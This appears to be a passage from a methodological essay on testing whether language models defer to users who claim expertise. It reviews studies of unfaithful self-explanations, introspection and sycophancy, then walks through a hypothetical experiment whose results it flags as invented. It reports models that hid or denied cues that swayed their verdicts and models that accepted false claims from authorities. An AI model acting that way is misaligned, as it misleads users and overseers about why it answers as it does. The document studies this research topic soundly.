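The best-known early evidence against trusting models' explanations comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). In one test, the prompt contained multiple-choice examples whose correct answer was always the first option. The models followed this pattern but didn't mention it in their written reasoning, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that later reasoning models sometimes wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using a hint. Denying a hint is worse than leaving it out, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

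Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested cues much closer to a credential. They showed six models pairs of texts and asked which text was better and why. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added an invented label for each text's origin, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." Other labels described the writer as educated or uneducated, old or young, male or female, or Black or white. Some said that a language model had written the text, or that it dated from 1950 or 2025.

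Each model judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. For the education labels, the shift in its verdicts is

$$\Pr(\text{picks text 1} \mid \text{text 1 "educated"}) - \Pr(\text{picks text 1} \mid \text{text 2 "educated"})$$

where the other text is always "uneducated". A judge that ignored the labels would score 0. These are the results for the stories, along with how often the explanations mentioned education, in percent:

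| Judge | Shift towards "educated" (stories) | Explanation mentions education (stories) | Explanation mentions education (factual answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 6.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13.0 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

A shift of 65 points means that Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on at least 65 of the 100 pairs of stories. Three of its 200 explanations (1.5%) mentioned education. So for at least 62 pairs, the verdict changed when the education labels changed, but neither explanation mentioned education. The same calculation for Qwen3 gives at least 48 pairs.

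When one factual answer was attributed to "a human expert" and the other to "an unknown source", GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18 points towards the expert's answer, compared with 7 points when the writer was described only as human. Its explanations never mentioned either label.

Mentioning a cue wasn't good evidence that it had influenced the verdict either. For factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the writer's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 25%, but their verdicts shifted by only 3 and 0 points, respectively. These are net shifts, so some individual verdicts may still have changed in opposite directions. Someone who read only the explanations would have suspected Qwen3 of racial bias in judging factual answers and missed most of its preference for educated storytellers.

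The education results partly fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain their judgments with reasons that seem plausible. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 often mentioned a writer's schooling when they judged factual explanations, where it is a plausible reason for trust. They seldom mentioned it when they judged stories, where it would be an odd reason for a preference, though it clearly affected their verdicts. The theory fits the results for the "expert" label less well, because GPT-4o never gave the label as a reason, even though it is about as plausible a reason as there could be.

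None of this shows that the models would have denied the influence. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", and the writer's education doesn't make a story better, even if it swayed the model. The models also had to give their verdict before explaining it. None of the six models is current. The labels described the writer of a text rather than the user, though the cardiologist is both, having written the claim that the model is judging.

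A direct question about influence might get more honest answers, but "yes" is such a plausible reply for the cardiologist that one "yes" is worth little. The experimenter needs many false claims, some where removing the credential changes the model's answer ($d = 1$) and some where it doesn't ($d = 0$). If $r = 1$ means that the model says the credential affected its answer, its reports are informative only if

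$$\Pr(r = 1 \mid d = 1) > \Pr(r = 1 \mid d = 0)$$

A model that says "yes" 90% of the time, whether or not the credential affected its answer, will be right about most of the cases where the credential mattered, but the experimenter can't use its reports to identify those cases.

### Looking for privileged access

A model would need what philosophers call privileged access, a way of finding out about its own states that others don't have, to do better than a plausible guess. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You can usually tell that you are hungry without observing your own behavior, while other people have to go by what you do and say.

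Language models could have a similar advantage. While a model writes about its answer, it can still draw on the activations it computed when it read the credential and wrote the answer. A different model given the same transcript has only the text. The question is whether models use this advantage at all.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. The questions included what the second character of a model's reply to a given prompt would be, and whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer at once, without writing out the reply or any reasoning. Before training on this task, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, and tested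 both on new kinds of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

More examples of Llama's behaviour barely improved GPT-4o's accuracy, which levelled off at about 35%. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o to answer prompts more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it about the change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't only repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

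The advantage disappeared in the test most relevant to deference, in which models predicted whether hints or follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure?", would change their answers. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time. The models also failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally computing the start of its reply and then extracting the feature in question. This process would let a model predict its answer without identifying the reasons for it.

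A model might also predict itself well just because it resembles itself more than it resembles anything else. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. They measured which of two sentences a model preferred in two ways. The direct measure was the difference in the probabilities the model gave them,

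$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

and the other, $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$, was how strongly the model favoured $S_1$ when asked which sentence was better English. If model $A$ has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin $B$:

$$\operatorname{corr}\left(\Delta_{\text{asked}}^A, \Delta_{\text{direct}}^A\right) > \operatorname{corr}\left(\Delta_{\text{asked}}^A, \Delta_{\text{direct}}^B\right)$$

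They found no such advantage. A model's stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own no better than that similarity would predict. Even within a single model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. These models had no training in predicting themselves, so the study doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues. It does suggest that the advantage Binder and colleagues found may come from differences between the models they compared, such as GPT-4o and Llama, rather than from a model's special access to itself.

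### Reporting trained preferences

Predicting an answer is different from reporting what went into it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested the second ability by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the decision-maker always chose the option with the higher total

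$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is a random weight between -100 and 100. The models trained on 50 choices per decision-maker but never saw the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The models learned to choose accordingly. When the researchers asked them in new conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute, the reported weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports, which could draw only on common sense, had correlations of 0.10 and -0.01. No conversation contained both choices and reports, so the models could not have inferred their preferences from their own answers, the way people do in Bem's theory.

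Training on correct reports for half of the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. It also raised GPT-4o's correlation for preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71. Some of the accuracy on these preferences may come from common sense, because a model's ordinary preferences about condos are probably similar to most people's.

This is the best evidence that a model can report what shapes its decisions, but Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to prefer low ceilings may also have taught it to describe itself as preferring them, so it could give the right description without drawing on the process that produces its choices.

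A model's report on how it weighs users' credentials would describe its habits rather than explain one answer. A model might correctly report that it gives credentials a lot of weight, but a user's credential could have made no difference to its answer about digoxin because the model already had the dose wrong. Reports about habits might be useful for predicting how a model treats experts on average, which is often what experiments on deference are meant to measure.

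### Planted thoughts

In an experiment at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*) tested whether a model uses its earlier activations when it explains something it has just said. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word, and it usually said that it had been an accident.

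Lindsey then repeated the test with a vector for "bread" added to the activations over the original sentence, before the reply. Claude now said more often that it had meant to say "bread". Adding a vector for another word, or adding the "bread" vector after the reply, didn't have the same effect. The text was identical each time, so an outside reader could not have told the cases apart. Claude's judgement about its reply must have depended partly on activations from before that reply.

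It is less clear that Claude was recalling an intention. The vector may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a sensible reply when Claude considered it afresh. Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy the sentence correctly, but this doesn't rule that possibility out.

When Claude said it had meant the word "bread", its claim depended on its internal state, but in the same reply it made up a reason for thinking of the word. In a manipulation check, then, evidence for one part of a model's report isn't evidence for the rest. A model could detect that its agreement about the dose was its own and still be guessing when it gives the user's credential as the reason.

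In a related experiment, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 reported a thought before mentioning the planted concept, and then named the concept, about 20% of the time. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, whereas the small models mentioned earlier became just as likely to say that the Moon is made of green cheese.

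Open models show the effect too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists a replication in a Qwen model, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) found the effect in three more models, though it was strangely sensitive to the prompt. A background document on introspection lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, whereas similar information had helped a smaller Qwen model. An experimenter could easily get opposite results from two reasonable prompts.

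Other work questions what the models are detecting. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Qwen and Llama models often noticed that something had been planted but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) did not alter the activations but added text to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

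Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. That would do little to explain deference, because a model might detect that its answer about digoxin was unusual without being able to identify whether the cause was the credential, the user's confident tone or a gap in its own knowledge. It might also detect nothing, since a doctor asking a medical question is not very unusual.

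### What an outside reader can match

In their study of temperature, Song and colleagues propose a practical standard for introspection, which requires the model's own method to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of a patient who sleeps while someone takes their temperature, then wakes up, reads the thermometer and reports a fever. The report is true and depends on the patient's real condition, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

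They applied this standard by showing each model's sentences, and the instructions that produced them, to the other models. The other models judged the temperature as accurately as the model that wrote the sentence. No model did better than chance, so the result mostly shows how such a test works.

Singh and colleagues give an example closer to deference. In earlier research, models had to predict how strongly they would hold on to a fact they knew, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. This strength was measured from their own activations and divided into three levels. Gemma 3 27B predicted the right level 48% of the time, which the earlier researchers took as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only how the model represents two words, such as "France" and "Rome", before any processing, and it was right 57% of the time.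 The classifier seems to have had more examples to learn from than the model did, but it had no access to the conflict whose outcome it was predicting. Perhaps models just hold on more strongly to facts about well-known things, and anyone can tell which things are well known.

An experimenter can test a model's report about a credential in the same way. Let $E_i$ be how much the credential raises model $A$'s rate of agreement with false claim $i$, measured by running the conversation many times with and without it. Let $R_i^A$ be $A$'s own rating of how much the credential influenced it, and $R_i^B$ the rating that an outside reader $B$ gives after reading the same transcript. The comparison is

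$$\operatorname{corr}\left(R^A, E\right) - \operatorname{corr}\left(R^B, E\right)$$

If the difference is clearly above zero, $A$'s report contains information that $B$ couldn't get from the text. The outside reader should be at least as capable as $A$. It should also be as similar to $A$ as possible, because of the problem with near-twins. A weak or very different reader would make almost any model look introspective.

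If the difference is close to zero, the report gives no evidence of privileged access but doesn't rule it out. Nisbett and Wilson used the similarity between people's explanations and observers' guesses as evidence that people lack access to their own reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* objected that this makes their hypothesis hard to test fairly. A person and an observer may agree because the real reason was obvious, and the person may still have known it directly.

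Asking the model whether the credential mattered takes one more reply. Deleting the credential and running the conversation again takes about as much computation, and anyone can do it. One rerun is a noisy measurement of the credential's influence, but a few more make it better. By Song and colleagues' standard, the model's own account of that influence would have to do better than such reruns. Binder and colleagues similarly note that, in their own tasks, running the model on a prompt is simpler than asking it to predict what it would say.

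A model's rating of the user's expertise can be useful even if an outside reader can match it, because the rating doesn't have to reveal anything private to the model. Suppose the tested model and an outside reader both rate the cardiologist 9 and an anonymous user 4. The credential is then legible, meaning that a competent reader can notice it in the text and understand what it implies. The experimenter needs to know this, especially if the cue is an email address or a few technical terms. Song, Mahowald and Hu reached a similar view of their grammar questions, where the models' answers contained information about language but gave no special insight into the models that produced them.

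The tested model's own rating also shows whether that model can read the cue. If the outside reader rates the two users 9 and 4 but the tested model rates both 7, the wording is fine, and the experimenter should check whether the tested model is giving a default answer or is too weak for the task. But the ratings can't show what caused the agreement about digoxin, because an outside reader that had never heard of the wrong dose would still give the cardiologist a 9.

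## A worked experiment on claimed expertise

Several experiments in 2026 varied who supported a wrong answer and counted how often language models agreed with it. None checked the models' estimates of the user's expertise, and in most the expert was someone other than the user.

### When the expert is not the user

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business. After a model chose one of four options, the researchers suggested a fifth, which was wrong. In the neutral wording, they only asked the model to consider the new option. In the assertive wording, they began with "I believe the correct answer is". In the authoritative wording, they attributed the suggestion to "the attending physician" or "a panel of senior economists" who had just reviewed the question. With the neutral wording, the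 models switched to the wrong option on an average of 31% of diagnosis questions and 13% of economics questions. They generally switched more often when the wording was more authoritative.

Guo and colleagues describe this as an effect of the user's perceived expertise, but the user is quoting the attending physician. The user could be a nurse, a student or the patient's daughter, and the physician's authority could influence the model's answer even if the model doesn't treat the user as someone who knows medicine. Unlike the other two wordings, the authoritative one also implies that somebody has checked the question.

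Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied rank more finely. They tested 11 models on exam questions, adding a line to each question saying that a person of a certain rank "thinks the answer is" a given option. Without this line, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly. A wrong suggestion from a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, and one from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6. The researchers didn't measure how expert the model thought either person was, or test claims about the user's own expertise.

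In the same experiment, the student's wrong suggestion raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy by 18.1 points. An extra line can evidently change a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to deference, so a question with no suggestion is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of an expert's suggestion. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes a useful control, a line that mentions an option without anyone endorsing it.

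Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared a quoted source with a user who claims expertise. In one version of each trivia question, a "verified source" gave the wrong answer. In the other, the user gave the same wrong answer, saying "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". This is how much each version raised the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
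|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | -3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | -0.1 | -1.4 |

Using the first column to measure deference to expert users would give badly wrong results for Grok and GPT-5.4. The second column doesn't isolate expertise either, because the comparison was with a question where the user gave no opinion. Some of GPT-OSS's 20.8 points may come from the opinion alone.

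Kumar and Chopra also found that the two cues partly depend on different directions in the models' activations. In Qwen3.5, removing the direction for the source reduced agreement with the source by 70 points and with the user by 17. Removing the direction for the user reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. They didn't ask the models about the user.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also compared the user's influence with that of other sources. Four frontier models followed a false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, than when the user simply believed it. When the user and a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

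That study included a manipulation check for who would see the answer, but not for expertise. Telling models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference to how often they followed the user. To check that the models had not ignored this information, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer. They also had the models choose between an option that earned points only if the user saw the response and one that earned a fixed number of points regardless. The second test is harder to pass by repeating the prompt, because the model has to use the information. Similar indirect requests could test whether a model has registered a user's claimed expertise.

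### The user's own claim

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, varied the user's expertise while keeping the opinion the same. They gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions. The user was an expert in the area, an expert in a different area or not an expert, and suggested a right or wrong answer. Average accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points between the three. Changing the stakes, from a user who was "just curious" to one who needed the answer for "a very important project", changed accuracy by at most 4 points. But when the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" thought the answer was, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 29 points.

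Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similarly small effect of claimed expertise. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) offers two explanations. The first is that models may discount such claims because any user can make them. The second is that Wang and colleagues had paired fields of expertise with questions at random, so a novice in statistics might be answering a question about quantum computing.

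The models may also have believed the user but trusted their own knowledge anyway. Seo and colleagues recorded only the models' answers and confidence, so they can't tell these explanations apart. It would have helped to ask the models how much the user knew and how likely the user was to really be an expert.

### The design

The following experiment varies the user's own expertise and measures how the model describes it. All the results are invented.

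The experimenter collects 400 false claims about heart drugs, such as the one about digoxin, so that a cardiologist's credential is always relevant. In each message, the user states one claim and asks whether it is right. The message begins with "I am a cardiologist" (the expert cue), "I have no medical training" (the novice cue) or neither. It also includes either "This is for a quiz" (low stakes) or "A relative of mine starts taking it tonight" (high stakes). Neither of these phrases suggests the user's occupation, as "my patient" would.

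Before the experiment, the model should answer the underlying questions many times without seeing the claims. Guo and colleagues did this and found that, on economics questions where Llama 3.3 70B always gave the same answer, it switched to the wrong suggestion 7% of the time, compared with 77% on the rest. In GPT-5.4, the authoritative wording changed only how steeply switching rose with the model's uncertainty. An experimenter who used only claims the model was certain were false might therefore find no effect from a credential that does sway the model when it is less certain.

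The check question is "From 1 to 10, how much does this user know about medicine?" The experimenter either leaves it out or asks it before the answer, after the answer, or in a separate branch. Combined with three cues and two levels of stakes, these four options make 24 conditions.

The experiment can use fewer than 24 sets of conversations. Two conversations per message are enough, or 4,800 in all, as long as the system prompt doesn't announce the question in advance. In the first, the model answers the user and is then asked for the rating. Because the question comes after the answer, it can't change it, so this conversation supplies both an answer without a prior question and a rating given afterwards. In the second, the model gives the rating first and then replies to the user. The experimenter can record the rating before asking for the reply, so there is no need for a separate branch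 that stops after the rating.

Suppose these are the results:

| Cue | Accepts claim, quiz | Accepts claim, relative | Accepts claim after rating the user | Rating in separate branch | Rating after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 46% | 38% | 55% | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| None | 36% | 24% | 34% | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Novice | 33% | 21% | 24% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The last three columns are averages over both levels of stakes. Without a prior question, the model accepts 42% of the expert's claims and 30% of the claims that come with no cue, so the credential raises acceptance by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 5. The novice cue lowers acceptance by 3 points, which could be chance. In the separate branch, the credential raises the rating by 3.5.

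By the formula given earlier for the bias from asking first, the reactivity effect is

$$(55 - 34) - (42 - 30) = 9$$

An experimenter who always asked first would have found an effect of 21 points instead of 12. The 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is probably real but could be small. Having the model rate something irrelevant first would again be a useful control.

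The model accepts fewer false claims when a relative is about to take the drug. The credential's effect is 10 points for the quiz and 14 for the relative, but the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points. The experiment gives good evidence that stakes make this model more careful, but no real evidence that they change how much it defers to a cardiologist. The experimenter can check whether the model noticed the stakes by asking it about them in further branches.

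### How many conversations are enough

To compare two acceptance rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent conversations needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell 50% from 60%, the experimenter needs about 385 conversations per group. Detecting an effect of 2 points, the largest that Seo and colleagues found for expertise, would take about 9,800 per group.

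Measuring reactivity takes more data than measuring the credential's effect because reactivity is the difference between two differences. Detecting a reactivity effect of 10 points would take about 770 conversations in each of four groups, four times the total needed to detect a credential effect of the same size.

Running the same claim 385 times can't replace testing 385 different claims, because it shows only how the model treats that one claim. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the repeats may add no information. Seo and colleagues ran a sample of questions five times with this setting and got identical outputs.

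Using the same claims in both groups can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the model accepts 14% of all the claims only with the credential and 4% only without it. The net effect is again 10 points, but now about 140 claims are enough, each run once with the credential and once without.

### Swapping the answers

A rating given after the answer could reflect the user's message, the model's own answer, or both. To separate them, the experimenter can swap the answers. In half of the cardiologist's conversations, the experimenter keeps the answer the model wrote for the cardiologist. In the other half, the experimenter replaces it with the answer the model wrote for the novice about the same claim. The novice's conversations get the reverse treatment. The model then rates the user in every conversation, and the experimenter fits

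$$R = a + bC + gA$$

where $R$ is the rating, $C$ is 1 if the message has the expert cue and 0 if it has the novice cue, and $A$ is 1 if the model wrote the answer for the expert and 0 if it wrote it for the novice. The coefficient $b$ is how much the cue adds to the rating, and $g$ is how much the answer adds. These are invented average ratings:

| Message | Answer written for the novice | Answer written for the expert |
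|---|---|---|
| States no medical training | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| States a job as a cardiologist | 7.6 | 8.8 |

Here $a$ is 2.9, $b$ is 4.7 and $g$ is 1.2. In the unswapped conversations, the two users' ratings differ by 5.9 points. The cue accounts for about 80% of that difference and the answer for about 20%.

With a subtler cue, the model's answer could affect the ratings more. Suppose the experimenter compares an email address at a heart hospital with an ordinary one and finds that $b$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 1.7. The ratings would still differ by 2.2 points in unswapped conversations, which might look like a successful check, but most of the difference would come from the model reading its own answer.

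The equation holds only if the two influences add together. They might not, because a cardiologist already rated 9 can't be rated much higher. If the answer changes one user's rating much more than the other's, the experimenter should report all four averages.

Before swapping the answers, the experimenter should also delete phrases such as "As a cardiologist, you'll know" from all of them, along with any written reasoning that mentions the user. Otherwise, the swap could carry the expertise cue into the novice's conversation.

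A model might notice that an answer is not the one it would have given. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models choose the better of two responses and then told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 1.5% of the time when its reasons were still in the conversation, but 51.7% of the time when it had stated its choice without giving reasons. Some models may therefore catch the error mainly by comparing the false account with what they wrote. An answer swap removes the original answer, so the model can't make that comparison.

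A model could still detect that the replacement is odd, for example when a patient leaflet is addressed to a cardiologist. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tests for something similar by secretly replacing a word throughout a model's reply. Judges record whether the model comments on the strange word, and separately whether it recognizes that someone replaced the word. The experimenter could have a judge check for such comments in addition to the ratings.

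The replacement should appear as the model's own reply, not as a quotation from another model. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see, but this bias almost disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. A model might also infer different things about the user from an answer attributed to another model.

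### Keeping the trials that fail the check

Some of the cardiologist's messages will get low ratings. Dropping these trials because the manipulation seems to have failed can make an effect appear where there is none.

Suppose that half of the 400 claims are plausible and half are absurd, and that the credential has no effect on the answer. The model accepts 60% of the plausible claims and 20% of the absurd ones, or 40% overall. But the model doubts the expertise of a cardiologist who says something absurd. It rates the cardiologist's expertise at 7 or higher for 90% of the plausible claims and only 30% of the absurd ones.

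If the experimenter drops every cardiologist trial with a rating below 7, 180 plausible claims and 60 absurd ones remain. The model accepted 108 of the plausible claims and 12 of the absurd ones, or 50% overall. Without the credential, no user is rated as high as 7, so every trial passes that condition's check and the acceptance rate stays at 40%. The credential appears to raise acceptance by 10 points, but only because plausible claims make up a larger share of the remaining cardiologist trials. Taking the ratings in a separate branch doesn't prevent this, since the claim is in both branches.

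Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) warn in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that dropping people who fail the check can seriously bias an experiment. They show how to calculate, without dropping anyone, the range in which the effect on those who would pass must lie. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023) explain in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* that controlling for the check can also bias the result, as can comparing the treatment's effect between people who passed and people who failed.

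They suggest instead measuring attention before the researcher assigns treatments, by having every participant read the same practice text and answer factual questions about it. In their studies, treatment effects were larger among people who did well on these questions. Similarly, an experimenter can first test on other messages whether a model rates doctors above novices, and use the results to choose models or wordings.

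Experiments on language models can also put the same claim through every condition, which experiments on people usually can't do. If ratings from separate runs show that a claim causes problems, the experimenter can drop it from every condition. The groups then still contain the same claims, although the result applies only to those that remain.

### Why a correlation is not mediation

In the same example, the ratings also predict the answers. The model accepts 50% of the cardiologist's claims when the rating is 7 or higher and 25% when it is lower. This is because plausible claims get both higher ratings and more acceptance. Neither the credential nor the perceived expertise affects the answers here, so it would be wrong to conclude from these percentages that the model defers more when it takes the user to be more expert.

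A standard mediation analysis would also get this wrong. It would find that the credential raises the share of high ratings from 0% to 60%, and that among users with the same credential, acceptance is 25 points higher when the rating is high. Multiplying the two gives an apparent effect of 15 points through perceived expertise. Since the total effect is zero, the analysis would also find a direct effect of -15 points, as if the credential lowered acceptance in some way unrelated to perceived expertise.

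The analysis fails because the experimenter assigned the credentials at random but not the ratings. Anything that affects both the rating and the answer, such as the plausibility of the claim or the confidence of its wording, can make one appear to affect the other. Controlling for plausibility would fix this example, but the experimenter can never be sure that no other factor affects both.

A rating from a separate branch can't be the mediator, since it doesn't exist in the conversation that contains the answer. At best, it measures an internal state that affects both the rating and the answer. Showing that requires changing the state and seeing whether the answer changes. Kumar and Chopra did this for the difference between a source and a user. They kept the text the same and shifted the activations of the words that named the speaker from the pattern for a verified source towards the pattern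 for a user. In three models, this removed 55% to 61% of the gap in agreement between the two. An experimenter with access to a model's activations could do the same with the cardiologist and the user who gives no credential.

### Cues that change other assumptions

A model fills in details that the prompt leaves out, and the claim "I am a cardiologist" can change what it fills in. Even a well-measured effect of the claim may therefore not be an effect of expertise.

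Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated this with prices. They had GPT-4o-mini play a grocery customer and randomly varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the usual price. When they asked the model to fill in other details, a higher price led it to fill in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. When they asked whether the customer would buy, simulated demand first rose with the price and then fell. In a survey of about 1,000 people, demand fell throughout.

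A user who claims to be a cardiologist may seem to the model older, richer and more confident than a user who states no job. The model may also assume that a pharmacist will catch any mistake, or that the cardiologist has an unusual patient in mind. Any of these could make the model more willing to accept a wrong dose, even if it doesn't trust the user's knowledge more.

Stating the missing details in the prompt can help, but it draws attention to them. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. In another test, adding details about the customers made the predictions more accurate at first, but then less accurate. A message saying that no pharmacist will check the dose might make the model more cautious for everyone.

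Their preferred solution is to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price is random. This reduced errors in predicting people's choices by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model. But it wouldn't work for an experiment on deference, because telling the model that the experimenter assigned the credential at random removes any reason to believe the credential and reveals that the model is being tested.

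The experimenter can instead measure the other assumptions in separate branches, and add a user with a different credential. A structural engineer has a similar level of education and status but no medical training. These numbers are also invented:

| | No cue | Engineer | Cardiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, 1 to 10 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| General education, 1 to 10 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
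| Confidence, 1 to 10 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Chance that someone else checks the dose | 30% | 28% | 65% |
| Accepts the false claim | 30% | 32% | 42% |

The model rates the engineer nearly the same as the cardiologist for education and confidence, but its acceptance rate for the engineer's claims is only 2 points higher than for claims with no cue. General status therefore probably explains little of the 12-point effect. The assumption that someone else will check the dose is a serious alternative explanation to expertise, because it rises only for the cardiologist. The experimenter could test this by stating in every message that a pharmacist will check the dose and seeing whether the credential's effect shrinks.

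The list of possible assumptions has no end, and these ratings have the same weaknesses as the rating of expertise.

### Reading the result

In the table below, "rating" means the rating given in the separate branch, and "answer" means the answer given without a prior question. A result counts as "no change" only if the margin of error rules out an effect large enough to matter. An experiment too small to detect a 10-point effect can't show that the credential made no difference.

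| Rating | Answer | What the experimenter can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The model can read the cue, and the cue affects the answer | Whether the cue works through perceived expertise or through another assumption |
| Changes | No change | The model can read the cue, but the cue has little effect on answers to these claims | Whether the model used the cue at all while answering, and whether it would defer on claims it is less sure about |
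| No change | Changes | The cue affects the answer, and the check question misses this | Whether the model gives everyone the same rating, avoids describing the user, or responds to something other than expertise |
| No change | No change | The cue, as worded, has little effect on either measure | Whether the cue is too weak, which an outside reader can help to test, or the model registers it without showing it, which indirect requests can help to test |
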